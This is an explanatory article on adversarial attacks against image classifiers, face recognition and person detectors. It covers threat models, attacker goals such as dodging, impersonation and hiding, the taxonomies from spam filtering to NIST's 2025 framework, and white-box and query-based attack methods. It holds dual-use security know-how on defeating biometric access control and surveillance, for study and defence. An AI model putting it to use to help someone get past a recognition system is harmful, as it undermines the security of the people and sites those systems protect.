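# Adversary goals and threat models in attacks on image classifiers: glasses, stickers and T-shirts that mislead recognition systems

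## How recognition systems work and what a threat model states

An image recognition system takes a picture and identifies what it shows, such as whose face it contains, whether a person is in view or which road sign is ahead. An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make that output wrong. Much of the early research altered image files directly, pixel by pixel. Since 2016, researchers have also printed calculated patterns on spectacle frames, stickers, hats and T-shirts, then tested whether a system using a camera misidentifies the wearer, misreads a sign or fails to detect a person. One of the earliest of these experiments, described in *Accessorize to a Crime* by Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, used eyeglass frames whose paper fronts cost about 22 cents each to print.

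These results are easy to misread because a pattern that defeats one system may depend on good lighting, an inattentive guard, or a copy of that system's software to design it. Security researchers therefore tie any claim about an attack or a defence to a threat model, which is a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and constraints. Writing one requires knowing how the system gets from a camera image to a decision.

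### From pixels to a decision

A digital colour picture is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. An image classifier is a function f that takes such a grid, x, and returns a probability for every class on a fixed list: f(x) = (p₁, …, p_N), where the N probabilities add up to 1. In the face recognition networks that Sharif and colleagues attacked, x had 224 × 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers, and the classes were people, ten in the smallest network and 2,622 in the largest. A training algorithm adjusts millions of numbers inside f, called parameters, until f gives a high probability to the correct class across a large set of labelled photographs.

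The last step usually turns raw scores into probabilities with the softmax formula, which divides e raised to the score of a class by the sum of e raised to each score on the list. If three people have raw scores of 4, 2 and 1, their probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the system picks the first person. Because the probabilities always add up to 1, even a stranger's face gets a best match among the listed people.

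A decision threshold helps the system reject strangers. The operator picks a number, say 0.85, and the system accepts the most probable name only if its probability exceeds that number, so the 0.84 above leads to a rejection. A higher threshold rejects more strangers, but also more legitimate users. On the ten-person network, Sharif and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.85 eliminated all false acceptances in their test data while the system still accepted 92.31% of genuine images. The tradeoff was worse on a network for 143 people. A threshold of 0.90 left a false acceptance rate of 0.4%, and reducing that rate to zero cut true acceptance from 92.01% to 41.42%, too low for practical use.

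### From a face to a name

A face recognition system combines this function with several other steps. First, a face detector finds the face by testing many rectangular windows of the picture and keeping those that resemble faces. The Viola-Jones detector, the dominant one in 2016, passes each window through a chain of increasingly complex classifiers and discards any window that fails one of them. A hiding attack, which aims to make a detector miss a face or a person, therefore has to fool only one classifier in that chain.

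Next, the software aligns the face by rotating, scaling and shifting it so that the eyes and mouth land in standard positions, and resizes the result to fit the network. The network's layers then reduce the aligned face to features, a list of numbers that stays roughly the same across photographs of one person and differs between people. When a system compares faces by the distance or angle between these lists, researchers call each list an embedding.

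Some systems pass the features to a classifier, which chooses among the people it was trained to recognize. Sharif and colleagues built two of their networks this way, keeping the first 37 layers of an existing network to compute features and training a new final stage on about 40 photographs per person. Other systems store a reference for each enrolled person, score how similar a new face is to it, and count a score above a threshold as a match. Adding a user to these systems requires only a stored photograph and no further training.

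ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), the international standard for accuracy tests, distinguishes two uses of biometric comparisons. In verification, the user claims an identity, for instance by presenting a passport, and the system compares the face with that one reference. In identification, the user claims no identity, and the system searches many or all of the references. Access control can use either method. *Facilitation and Access Control* (2021), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), examined identification, or one-to-many search, for travellers passing through airports.

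Identification compares one face with many, so it has more chances to make a mistake than a single comparison does. The false match rate (FMR) is the probability that one comparison with the wrong person produces a match. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the probability that a search through N people returns at least one false match as 1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ, which is close to N × FMR when that product is small. At one false match per million comparisons, a stranger at a door with 500 enrolled staff has about one chance in 2,000 of matching somebody. In a gallery of 12 million people, the same setting produces an average of twelve false matches per search, so at least one is almost certain. Operators of large galleries must therefore either set a much stricter threshold or use no threshold and give a human examiner a ranked list of candidates. The formula does not fit every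 product, because a significant minority of search algorithms do not run N separate comparisons. Some of these keep the false positive rate steady as the gallery grows.

### Finding people in a scene

A surveillance picture may contain no people or twenty, so a person detector returns a list of boxes rather than a single list of probabilities. Each box has a position, a size and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software discards boxes that score below a cut-off, merges boxes that overlap heavily, and reports the rest. The cut-off works like the threshold at a door. Lowering it makes the software more likely to report a coat stand as a person, and raising it makes the software more likely to miss people in shadow.

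Suppose a detector draws three overlapping boxes around a man in a car park, with scores of 0.92, 0.81 and 0.40, and the cut-off is 0.5. The system reports one person. To hide him, a pattern on his shirt must bring both of the higher scores below 0.5 without lifting the third above it. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) rate object detectors as harder targets than image classifiers because the attacker has to beat many boxes at different scales.

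### The parts of a threat model

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gives a wrong output. The alteration is called a perturbation. For an input x and a model f, the attacker looks for a perturbation r that makes f(x + r) favour a wrong class. In an image file, r is a change to pixel values. With a pair of glasses, the attacker changes only the object, and what the camera records also depends on the lighting, the distance and the angle of the head.

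Attacks of this sort are evasion attacks, in which the attacker changes only the input to a trained model. In a poisoning attack, the attacker interferes with the training data or the training process. What Vassilev and colleagues call a backdoor attack combines the two. The attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later shows the same pattern to the trained model to trigger the error.

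The four parts of a threat model pin down who is attacking and how:

- The goal is the wrong output that the attacker wants. In dodging, the wearer wants a face recognition system to fail to recognise them. In impersonation, the wearer wants to pass as one chosen other person.
- Knowledge covers what the attacker has learned about the system, from nothing at all to every parameter.
- Capability covers what the attacker can change or do: edit a file, wear an object, submit test images, tamper with training data.
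- Constraints are the limits the attacker must respect, such as the size of the pattern, the number of tries, or the need to look ordinary to a guard.

Sharif and colleagues specified all four parts of their threat model. Their attacker wanted to dodge recognition or impersonate someone else, knew the network's architecture and parameters, could alter their own appearance but not the training data, and had to avoid raising the suspicion of anyone nearby or watching the camera feed. If any of these parts changed, the experiment would support a different conclusion.

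A laboratory might fit a face recognition camera to its entrance, enrol ten staff, set the threshold at 0.85 and announce that the system is secure. This may well be true against a passer-by who tries the door with their own face. A visitor who holds up a staff member's photograph needs no knowledge of the network, and whether the door opens depends on whether the system checks for a live face and whether anyone is standing next to it. A former contractor who kept a copy of the network can compute a pattern for a pair of glasses that misleads the system without arousing a receptionist's suspicion. An administrator who can add pictures to the training set can file their own face under the director's name, after which the threshold offers no protection.

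Another attacker is an employee who wants to move about the building unrecorded. Dodging recognition doesn't help this person at the locked door, but it is their whole aim if the same software logs faces in the corridor. The laboratory's announcement could be true of the passer-by and false of the other four, and no test could prove it right or wrong until the laboratory specifies an attacker.

### The impostor who makes no effort

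Published accuracy figures rest on a very weak threat model, in which the attacker is a zero-effort impostor. AKIT's *zero-effort impostor attempt*, an entry in an Estonian online glossary, gives the ISO definition, in which a person presents their own face or finger as though checking it against their own record, but the system compares it with somebody else's. No one in such a test wears a disguise or studies the software, and often no one stands in front of a camera. Under *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the rules that the FIDO Alliance, an industry body, uses to certify biometric products, laboratories compute the false accept rate offline by pairing stored recordings of some people with the stored references of others. The rate is the share of these pairings that the system accepts.

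By this measure face recognition is very good. In 2019 NIST reported that, with good portrait photographs, the best algorithms failed to rank the right person first in only about 0.1% of searches among 12 million people. In March 2026 Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* described an algorithm that placed 112th in one category of NIST's one-to-one tests, which had more than 350 entries. Even that algorithm missed only about 1.1% of genuine matches at a false match rate of one in a million.

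None of this measures resistance to attack, as the bodies that write the tests acknowledge. The ISO/IEC standard excludes people who deliberately try to subvert a system from its scope. The FIDO Alliance warns that the false accept rate gives no information about dedicated attacks, and it sets a separate limit for them. At its highest level for login devices, ordinary false accepts must stay below 1 in 10,000, while impostors who present an artefact may succeed up to 7% of the time, a limit 700 times as high. Passing the artefact test covers only the kinds of artefact that the laboratory tried.

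A false accept rate is an average over faces as they happen to occur, but an attacker with a copy of the network computes, over a few hundred small steps, the pattern that most raises the probability of one particular name. Such patterns hardly ever turn up among ordinary photographs, so a larger test of the same kind would not find them either. On the ten-person network, with the threshold that had produced no false acceptances, one of the researchers in the glasses experiment passed as a chosen colleague in 75% of her images. This shows that a measured rate of zero did not rule out such an attack, although three wearers in one windowless room are too few to estimate how often it would succeed elsewhere.

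Miss rates are also a poor guide to how a watchlist camera performs against someone trying to dodge recognition, because they come from tests on people who want the system to recognise them or at least do nothing to prevent it.

### What counts as one success

An attack success rate means little unless the reader knows what it is a percentage of. The 75% above is a percentage of images. The researchers took 30 to 50 photographs of each wearer in a session, with small changes of pose, and counted how many the network misclassified as intended. A recognition system that controls a door does not decide image by image. The FIDO Alliance distinguishes a verification attempt, which leads to a comparison, from a transaction, which may include several attempts and ends in acceptance or rejection. A device might allow five transactions before it asks for a PIN.

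Repeated tries can make a weak attack useful. Two of the impersonations that Sharif and colleagues tested worked in only about 16% of images when the system simply chose the most probable name. If each try at a door had that chance independently, an attacker would succeed at least once in five tries 58% of the time, and in twenty tries about 97% of the time. These estimates favor the attacker, because the same face in the same glasses under the same lamp tends to fail the same way each time. When the researchers applied a threshold, both impersonations fell to 0% of images, so limiting the number of tries would have made no difference.

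A person hiding from a video camera has to keep evading detection for as long as the alarm rule demands, whereas an impersonator at a door needs to succeed only once. If a T-shirt defeats a person detector in 90% of frames and the camera records 25 frames a second, the detector will still find the wearer in about 25 of the 250 frames recorded over ten seconds. If one detection triggers the alarm, the shirt will fail, probably within the first second. If the alarm needs a full second of unbroken detections and the detections are scattered, it will not go off.

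## How attackers' goals were classified, 2004 to 2015

Whether a printed shirt or pair of glasses has worked depends on its wearer's goal. Computer scientists began classifying attackers' goals more than a decade before the first printed glasses, with spammers in mind. A spammer wants a filter to give a wrong answer, but changing an email to fool the filter makes the email worse. Both the goal and this trade-off later carried over to attacks on image classifiers.

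### What a spammer gains and pays

The standard spam filter of the early 2000s used naive Bayes, a method that scores each word by ln(P(word | spam) / P(word | ordinary mail)), adds up the scores and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. The word "free" raises the total, and a word common in the recipient's ordinary mail lowers it. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats filtering as a game between such a filter and a spammer who knows all its scores. The spammer earns a fixed reward for each spam that gets through, but each change to a message has a cost, so the spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings the total below the threshold. If even that set costs more than the reward, the spammer leaves the message alone. The cost is mainly lost sales, because a heavily disguised advertisement no longer sells anything.

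They tried this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spams sent to the same list. With a reward of 20 and a cost of 1 per word, the spammer could add up to 20 words. The filter missed 94 of the unaltered spams, and all 481 once the spammer could add words. Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that estimates, for each innocent-looking message, how likely it is that a spammer produced it by altering a spam at the lowest possible cost. This filter missed 93 spams under attack, about as many as the original had missed without one. This result assumes that both sides know each other's costs and that the spammer plays the expected strategy. When the researchers ran the game for further rounds, it never settled. The words that spammers added became suspicious, so spammers dropped them, and the same words then became innocent enough to use again.

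Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that spammers rarely know a filter perfectly. Their spammer sends test messages to an account behind the filter, sees which ones arrive, and tries to find the cheapest message that passes:

MAC(c, a) = min a(x), over all messages x with c(x) = 0

Here c(x) = 0 means that filter c lets x through, a(x) measures how far x falls short of the ideal spam email, and MAC stands for minimal adversarial cost. The search starts from a legitimate email, which passes the filter, and moves it towards the ideal spam email by undoing one difference between them at a time or replacing two differences with one. It keeps each change if the email still passes.

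Against filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, more than half of the completed searches came within 17% of the fewest possible word changes, and none exceeded that minimum by more than 50%. The median search took between about 9,000 and 261,000 test messages, depending on the filter and the word list. In 16.3% of runs against one filter and 27.6% against the other, the search could not start because no permitted change of words altered the filter's classification. A spammer could then try again with another pair of emails.

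### Eight classes of attack

All these spammers wanted to get a bad message through. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) considered what else an attacker might want from a system that learns. Their running example was an intrusion detection system, software that labels network traffic as normal or as an intrusion. They sorted attacks by three properties.

- **Influence.** A causative attack alters the training data, as in poisoning. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and works on the finished system, either by probing it for information or by finding inputs that it gets wrong. Evasion attacks belong here.
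- **Security violation.** In an integrity attack, hostile input passes as harmless. In an availability attack, the system makes so many errors that nobody can use it.
- **Specificity.** A targeted attack concerns one input or a small set. An indiscriminate attacker is content with any input from a broad class, such as any intrusion that gets through.

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, tied the violations more closely to the two errors that a detector can make. Integrity attacks work through false negatives, which are hostile inputs that the detector misses. Availability attacks usually work through false positives, which are false alarms that block legitimate inputs. Two options on each of three axes give eight classes, and the 2010 paper illustrates them with attacks on email:

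| | Integrity: spam gets through | Availability: legitimate mail suffers |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, targeted | Mistrain the filter to pass one particular spam | Mistrain the filter to block one particular message |
| Causative, indiscriminate | Mistrain the filter to pass any one of several spams | Mistrain the filter to block much of the normal mail |
| Exploratory, targeted | Disguise one chosen spam | Flood one chosen inbox with unwanted replies |
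| Exploratory, indiscriminate | Disguise whichever spam will pass | Flood any of several inboxes |

A causative integrity attack can look harmless while it is under way. Barreno and colleagues imagine a spammer who wants to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" but first sends "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" This message is sensible advice and uses the same words as the pitch. If a filter looks only at which words are present and retrains on this message as legitimate mail, it will be more likely to let the pitch through.

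Availability attacks can also serve an integrity goal. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), which shares its title with the later NIST taxonomy, described a dictionary attack on SpamBayes, a statistical spam filter. The attacker sends emails that contain a whole dictionary. Once the filter has trained on them as spam, it treats every word in the dictionary as a stronger sign of spam and starts to block ordinary mail. A small percentage of such messages in the training set did great damage. The victim will probably switch the filter off and then see all the advertisements. The paper also added a third violation, privacy, in which the attacker uses the system's responses to infer confidential information about its users or training data.

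The terms "positive" and "negative" can be confusing when applied to faces instead of email. Barreno and colleagues call a hostile input a positive. This fits a watch-list camera, where a match means that a wanted person is present, so a missed match is an integrity violation. At a door, however, a match means a legitimate user. An intruder gets in through a false match, which a face recognition engineer calls a false positive but which is equivalent to a false negative in the taxonomy. Asking whether somebody hostile got through avoids the confusion.

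Barreno and colleagues limited their analysis to systems that label inputs as harmful or benign, and left systems with more labels to future work. This suits a spam filter, which can be wrong about a given message in only one way. But a face recognition network with 2,622 names can misidentify a face in 2,621 ways, and an attacker may care which one occurs.

### Papernot's four goals

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, took up the case of many classes. They considered attacks on a trained network only, and listed four goals:

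- **Confidence reduction:** lower the probability that the network gives to the original class, so that its answer becomes ambiguous.
- **Misclassification:** change the answer to any class other than the original one.
- **Targeted misclassification:** produce an input that the network assigns to one chosen class. The input need not show anything. Papernot and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network labelled a picture of noise as a television with high confidence.
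- **Source/target misclassification:** take a specific input and move it to a specific wrong class. In another experiment they cite, small changes to a picture of a vehicle led a network to classify it as an ostrich.

Their own experiment tested source/target misclassification on a network that classifies handwritten digits. The attacker knows the network's architecture and parameters, and uses them to calculate how much each output would change if a given pixel became brighter. The program finds the pair of pixels that most effectively raises the output for the chosen digit while lowering the sum of the other outputs, sets both pixels to full brightness and recalculates. It stops when the network classifies the image as the chosen digit or when 14.5% of the image has been changed.

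Papernot and colleagues ran this attack on 30,000 images, with each of the nine wrong digits as a target in turn. The network read 97.10% of the resulting 270,000 altered images as the chosen digit, and the successful ones differed from the originals in 32 of 784 pixels on average. Images were usually hard to turn into a 1 or a 7 and easy to turn into a 0, 8 or 9. Most of the difference in difficulty came from getting the network to stop reading the original digit. After that, reaching the chosen target took a similar amount of further change for every pair of digits. If faces behaved the same way, a person who had managed to dodge recognition would already have made much of the change needed to impersonate someone, but digitally altered images of ten digits on a plain background are weak evidence for that.

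The new list also gave the word "targeted" a second meaning. Barreno and colleagues call an attack targeted if the attacker cares which input the system gets wrong, while Papernot and colleagues call it targeted if the attacker cares which wrong answer the system gives. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) introduced a separate term, error specificity, for the choice of wrong answer, and *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) kept it apart from attack specificity, the choice of input. A smuggler who wants to get one courier past a camera under any other name cares about the input but not the specific error, while a vandal whose sticker makes every road sign read as a speed limit cares about the specific error but not the input. In work on images, "targeted" now usually refers to the choice of wrong answer.

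### The goals as formulas

To compute a pattern, an attacker has to express the goal as a number that a program can raise or lower. This is usually the loss, which measures how badly the network's output fits a given class. For a network that returns probabilities, the loss is commonly L(f(x), k) = −ln p_k, where p_k is the probability of class k. It is 0 when p_k is 1 and grows without limit as p_k approaches 0. The attacker changes the loss by adjusting the input, not the parameters that training adjusts to lower it.

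Let y be the true class, t the class that the attacker has chosen, and R the set of changes that the attacker can make, for instance all patterns that fit on the front of a pair of spectacles. The untargeted goal raises the loss on the true class:

maximise L(f(x + r), y) over all r in R

The targeted goal lowers the loss on the chosen class:

minimise L(f(x + r), t) over all r in R

Both formulas fix the permitted changes and maximise the effect. Papernot and colleagues instead fixed the effect and sought the smallest change: minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = Y*, where ‖r‖ is the size of the change and Y* is the output the attacker wants. This problem has the same form as the one Lowd and Meek set their spammer, except that the attacker alters pixels instead of words.

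### Four people and one door

For example, a door might have four enrolled people, Anna, Boris, Clara and David, and open when the network gives one of them a probability above 0.85. When Anna stands in front of the camera without a disguise, the network returns (0.90, 0.06, 0.03, 0.01), and the door opens. She then tries three patterns.

| Probabilities for Anna, Boris, Clara, David | Loss on Anna | Loss on Clara | Goal achieved | Door |
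|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.90, 0.06, 0.03, 0.01) | 0.11 | 3.51 | None | Opens for Anna |
| (0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.05) | 0.51 | 2.30 | Confidence reduction | Stays shut |
| (0.30, 0.50, 0.15, 0.05) | 1.20 | 1.90 | Misclassification | Stays shut |
| (0.05, 0.03, 0.90, 0.02) | 3.00 | 0.11 | Source/target misclassification | Opens for "Clara" |

When the network outputs (0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.05), Anna is still its best guess, so a researcher who counts wrong names would count the attack as a failure. But the door stays shut because 0.60 is below the threshold, so if she wanted to go unrecognised, she has succeeded. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) reduced the list of goals to three kinds and remarked that work on adversarial examples did not explore confidence reduction. This omission matters for any system with a threshold, because a drop in confidence can be enough for an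 attacker who wants to go unrecognised.

The output (0.30, 0.50, 0.15, 0.05) is a full misclassification, since Boris now has the highest probability. The door stays closed, because 0.50 is also below the threshold. An attack that produced this result every time would have a 100% success rate in an untargeted experiment but would never open the door. Only the output (0.05, 0.03, 0.90, 0.02) gets the wearer in under another name, which requires a high probability for Clara as well as a low one for Anna.

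The loss on Anna rises in every row and is highest in the row where she passes as Clara. A program with the untargeted goal may therefore produce an impersonation by accident, but the formula isn't designed to produce one, because the loss doesn't depend on where the lost probability goes.

The untargeted formula pushes an image away from its true class, and a stranger who is not among the four has none. The stranger therefore needs the targeted formula, but usually doesn't mind which of the four names gets them in. They can compute a pattern for each name and keep whichever works best, so a test against one randomly chosen colleague may understate the risk. The uneven results for digits suggest that the choice of name could matter a good deal.

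### What harms a watch list and what harms a door

Dodging corresponds to misclassification, or only to confidence reduction if the system applies a threshold. Impersonation is source/target misclassification, with the wearer's own face as the source. If the system compares embeddings, a dodger increases the distance between their embedding and their own stored reference, while an impersonator reduces the distance to someone else's.

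A hiding attack applies confidence reduction to every box that the detector draws around the person. An attacker can also do the opposite and make the detector detect a face or a person where there is none. This resembles Papernot's targeted misclassification, since the picture need not contain anything of the detected class.

The consequences depend on what the system is for:

| Attack | Camera with a watch list | Locked door |
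|---|---|---|
| Dodging | A wanted person walks past without an alert | An enrolled wearer is shut out |
| Impersonation | An alert names the wrong wanted person, or no alert sounds if the other person is not on the list | The wearer enters as somebody else |
| Hiding | The search never starts, because no face reaches it | The door stays shut |
| False detection | Staff investigate people who are not there, if the false face also matches someone listed | Nothing happens, unless the false face also matches someone enrolled |

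A watch list fails when the system misses a match, so attackers defeat it by dodging or hiding. At a door, the main danger is impersonation, because the system fails by accepting a false match. Raising the match threshold makes impersonation harder at a door, but it makes dodging easier on a watch list, because a smaller drop in similarity is enough to prevent an alert. A research result on dodging is therefore of very little use for judging whether an intruder could get through a door.

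False alarms can still defeat a watch list, as blocked mail defeated the spam filter. Guards who keep responding to false alerts may start to ignore alerts or turn the system off, and a wanted person can then walk past undisguised. Barreno and colleagues found few published attacks of this kind, in which the attacker causes many errors in a learning system without altering its training. They suspected that anyone who wants to disrupt a service has easier ways to do it. An attacker could disable a camera, for example, by cutting its cable.

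### Not being noticed by people

Besides fooling the network, an attacker may want people to see nothing odd. Papernot and colleagues made this part of the definition, so an altered 3 must still look like a 3 to a person while the network classifies it as another digit. They tested this with 349 people recruited online, who named the digit correctly in 95.3% of unaltered images and in about 90% of images in which the attack had changed fewer than 14.29% of the pixels. Above that threshold, the figure fell to 71%. Nearly all the successful attacks stayed below the threshold.

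The participants were asked only to name the digit, not to judge whether the picture looked altered. A 3 with thirty stray white dots is still easy to recognise as a 3, but it looks strange. Looking strange matters more than being recognisable when a receptionist is watching the door, which is why later studies of printed glasses measured how conspicuous they look. When the attack uses a physical object, the size of the change to the image is also a poor guide to how noticeable it is. Spectacle frames alter hundreds of pixels by large amounts but may draw no attention, because people commonly wear them.

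An attacker can combine the two goals in a single formula:

minimise L(f(x + r), t) + λ · c(r) over all r in R

Here c(r) is a penalty for the change, based for example on how odd it looks, and λ sets how much the attacker cares about that penalty. When λ is zero, the attacker doesn't care how odd the change looks. Dalvi's spammer faced a similar trade-off, but risked losing sales rather than arousing suspicion.

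Serban and colleagues doubted that the second goal deserved so much attention. They argued that most systems run with no person watching and that a program does not treat large changes differently from small ones, so it is unclear why an attacker would bother to keep a change small. They conceded that an unnoticed attack can keep working for longer. Their objection is strong when a camera is unattended but much weaker when an entrance is staffed.

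### NIST's version in 2025

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues keeps the three violations that Huang and colleagues listed in 2011, under the names availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise. It classifies what attackers control and what they know separately from these goals. An availability breakdown is now any deliberate disruption of other users' timely and reliable access. This includes energy-latency attacks, in which the attacker sends inputs that make a network compute for longer or use more power. Barreno and colleagues anticipated something similar in 2010 with emails full of images, which take a filter far longer to check than text.

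The meaning of "integrity" has also broadened. In the 2010 scheme, it referred to hostile inputs that the system failed to catch. Vassilev and colleagues apply it to any interference that makes a system perform badly at its intended task and give the predictions the attacker wants. A poster that makes a camera report a crowd in an empty street would be an availability attack under the 2010 scheme if the false alarms made the system useless. Under NIST's wording, it is an integrity violation because the attacker has obtained a chosen wrong output. Counts of "integrity attacks" from the two periods therefore do not cover the same set of attacks.

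Vassilev and colleagues define evasion more narrowly than common usage does. In their definition, the adversary seeks examples whose classification can be "changed to an arbitrary class of the attacker's choice", often with a minimal change. Read literally, this covers only targeted attacks. It would exclude Anna when she only wants the door system not to recognize her, and a person whose shirt brings the score of every detection box below the cut-off. They do not keep to this literal reading, since they also describe untargeted attacks and include glasses for evading recognition and attacks on object detectors among their examples. Defining evasion as manipulating the input to an already trained model covers all these cases and allows the goal to be stated separately.

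## What different levels of access allow, 2013 to 2017

To make a recognition system identify Anna as Clara, an attacker has to know which changes to Anna's picture raise the probability of Clara. A typical network takes in about 150,000 numbers per picture, and any of them could be changed. An attacker with a copy of the network can work out in one calculation how each number affects that probability. An attacker who can only show pictures to the system has to use trial and error, and one who cannot even do that has to develop the attack on a similar network and hope it also works on the target. Between 2013 and 2017, researchers found a method for each of these levels of access.

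### Knowledge and capability

In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues distinguish three levels of knowledge. White-box access means full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. With black-box access the attacker knows little or nothing about the inside, though they may be able to send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access covers everything in between. The taxonomy also lists six capabilities:

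- **Training data control:** insert or modify some of the training samples.
- **Model control:** change the model's parameters, for instance to plant a hidden trigger.
- **Testing data control:** alter the inputs that the finished model receives.
- **Label limit:** a restriction more than a power, under which the attacker cannot choose the labels of poisoned samples.
- **Source code control:** modify the learning software or a library that it uses.
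- **Query access:** send inputs to the model and receive labels or confidence scores.

A person who wears printed glasses to mislead a recognition system has testing data control, meaning they can change the input that the system classifies. How they can design the print depends on what they know about the system and whether they can query it.

### White-box access

An attacker who has the parameters can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, a list of how fast the loss changes as each pixel value rises. Backpropagation, which training software already uses to compute gradients with respect to the parameters, computes this gradient in a single backward pass through the network.

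Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, used gradients against classifiers that sort inputs into malicious and legitimate. Such a classifier computes a score g(x) and labels x malicious if the score is positive. The attacker starts from a malicious input x⁰ and solves:

minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

Here d is the distance between the altered input and the original, and d_max is the largest distance the attacker will accept. The program takes a small step in the direction that lowers g fastest, recomputes the gradient and repeats. If a step goes past d_max, the program moves the input back to the limit. The researchers had the program continue past the point where the label flips, because an operator could defeat a barely successful attack by adjusting the threshold slightly.

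They demonstrated this on a picture of a handwritten 3, which the attack had to make the classifier read as a 7. The attack could change the picture by up to 5,000 grey levels in total, equivalent to turning about 20 of the 784 pixels from black to white, and each step changed it by 10 grey levels. The classifier reliably read the result as a 7, although the picture only weakly resembled one.

A more practical test used malicious PDF files. The attacker could add keywords to a file but not remove any. Five to ten added keywords were almost always enough to get past a linear classifier, which scores a file by a weighted sum of its keyword counts. Neural networks appeared much harder to evade, but only because their scores were nearly flat over large regions, where the gradient didn't show which changes would help. The attack succeeded once the researchers added a term that rewarded resemblance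 to known legitimate files, so a failed gradient attack is weak evidence that a model is secure.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, independently attacked deep image networks and gave adversarial examples their name. They looked for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label t:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = t and 0 ≤ x + r ≤ 1

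In this formula f returns a label, ‖r‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and the last condition keeps every pixel between black and white. Solving this exactly is too hard for a deep network, so they put a price c on the size of the change and minimised a sum:

minimise c · ‖r‖ + L(x + r, t)

A heavy penalty on the size of the change keeps it small but may leave the label as it was. The attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) therefore tries different values of c, the constant that sets the balance between keeping the change small and changing the label, and looks for the one that gives the smallest successful change.

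Szegedy and colleagues found a small change that caused a misclassification for every image they tried. They made AlexNet, a network for classifying photographs, label randomly chosen pictures as an ostrich with an average distortion of about 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Handwritten digits with so much random noise that people could hardly read them were still classified correctly about half the time, while calculated changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

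### Why many small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained this gap with a linear classifier. Its score is a weighted sum of the pixels, w₁x₁ + … + w_nx_n. If the attacker may change each pixel by at most ε, the best plan is to raise every pixel with a positive weight by ε and lower every pixel with a negative weight by ε. Every change then pushes the score the same way, and the total shift is

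ε × m × n

where m is the average absolute weight and n the number of pixels. Take 1,000 pixels, an average absolute weight of 0.01 and a change of 0.1 per pixel. Each pixel moves the score by only 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, but 1,000 of them move it by 1.0. If the classifier converts scores to probabilities in the usual way for two classes, a shift from −0.5 to +0.5 takes the probability of the wrong class from 38% to 62%, and the decision flips.

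Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the weights have the same absolute value, raising or lowering each pixel at random typically moves the score by about 0.03 instead of 1.0. An attacker needs the signs of the weights, which white-box access provides.

The shift also grows with the number of pixels, so a larger picture allows a smaller change to each one. A person wearing glasses can instead change only a small part of the picture, but by a large amount. Changing 200 of the 1,000 pixels by 0.5 each gives 200 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 1.0, the same shift as before.

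A deep network has no single list of weights, so Goodfellow and colleagues used the gradient in its place:

r = ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

This is the fast gradient sign method. It is untargeted, raising the loss on the true class y, and needs only one gradient calculation per image. With ε = 0.25 on handwritten digits, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered test images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. For a photograph, a change of 0.007 per pixel, about the smallest step an image file can store, changed the answer of GoogLeNet, another large image network. The method usually alters an image more than the search by Szegedy and colleagues, but it is much faster. Later attacks often take many small gradient steps and bring the input back within the permitted limit after each one, as the 2013 attack on PDF filters did.

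The arithmetic is exact for linear classifiers, but the explanation is doubtful for deep networks. It assumes that the network behaves like one weighted sum all the way from the original image to the altered one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found that the two images lay in different linear regions, and that the network's output had more bends along the gradient sign direction than along a random one. The method works on these networks, but it cannot be only because they are "too linear".

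### Seeing scores or only labels

An attacker with black-box access cannot compute the gradient directly, but can estimate it if the system returns probabilities. They raise a single pixel value slightly above its original level and query the probability of the target class, then lower it slightly below that level and query again. The difference between the two probabilities, divided by the difference between the two pixel values, approximates one entry of the gradient. Doing this for every value in a 224 × 224 colour picture would take about 300,000 queries for a single step, so practical attacks use fewer.

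LocalSearch, an attack that uses the scores a model returns, changes a few pixels at a time and keeps the version with the lowest probability for the original label. *ZOO* (2017) estimated gradients from a network's outputs and performed about as well as a leading white-box attack, but needed more iterations. Sharif and colleagues also used returned scores in their attack on Face++, a commercial face recognition service.

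A system that reveals only its final decision, such as a door that opens or stays shut, gives an attacker much less information than one that also returns confidence scores. Most small changes to the image leave the label unchanged, so the attacker learns almost nothing from them and has to search close to the decision boundary, where the label flips. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) notes that cloud vision services and biometric systems often reveal only this final label.

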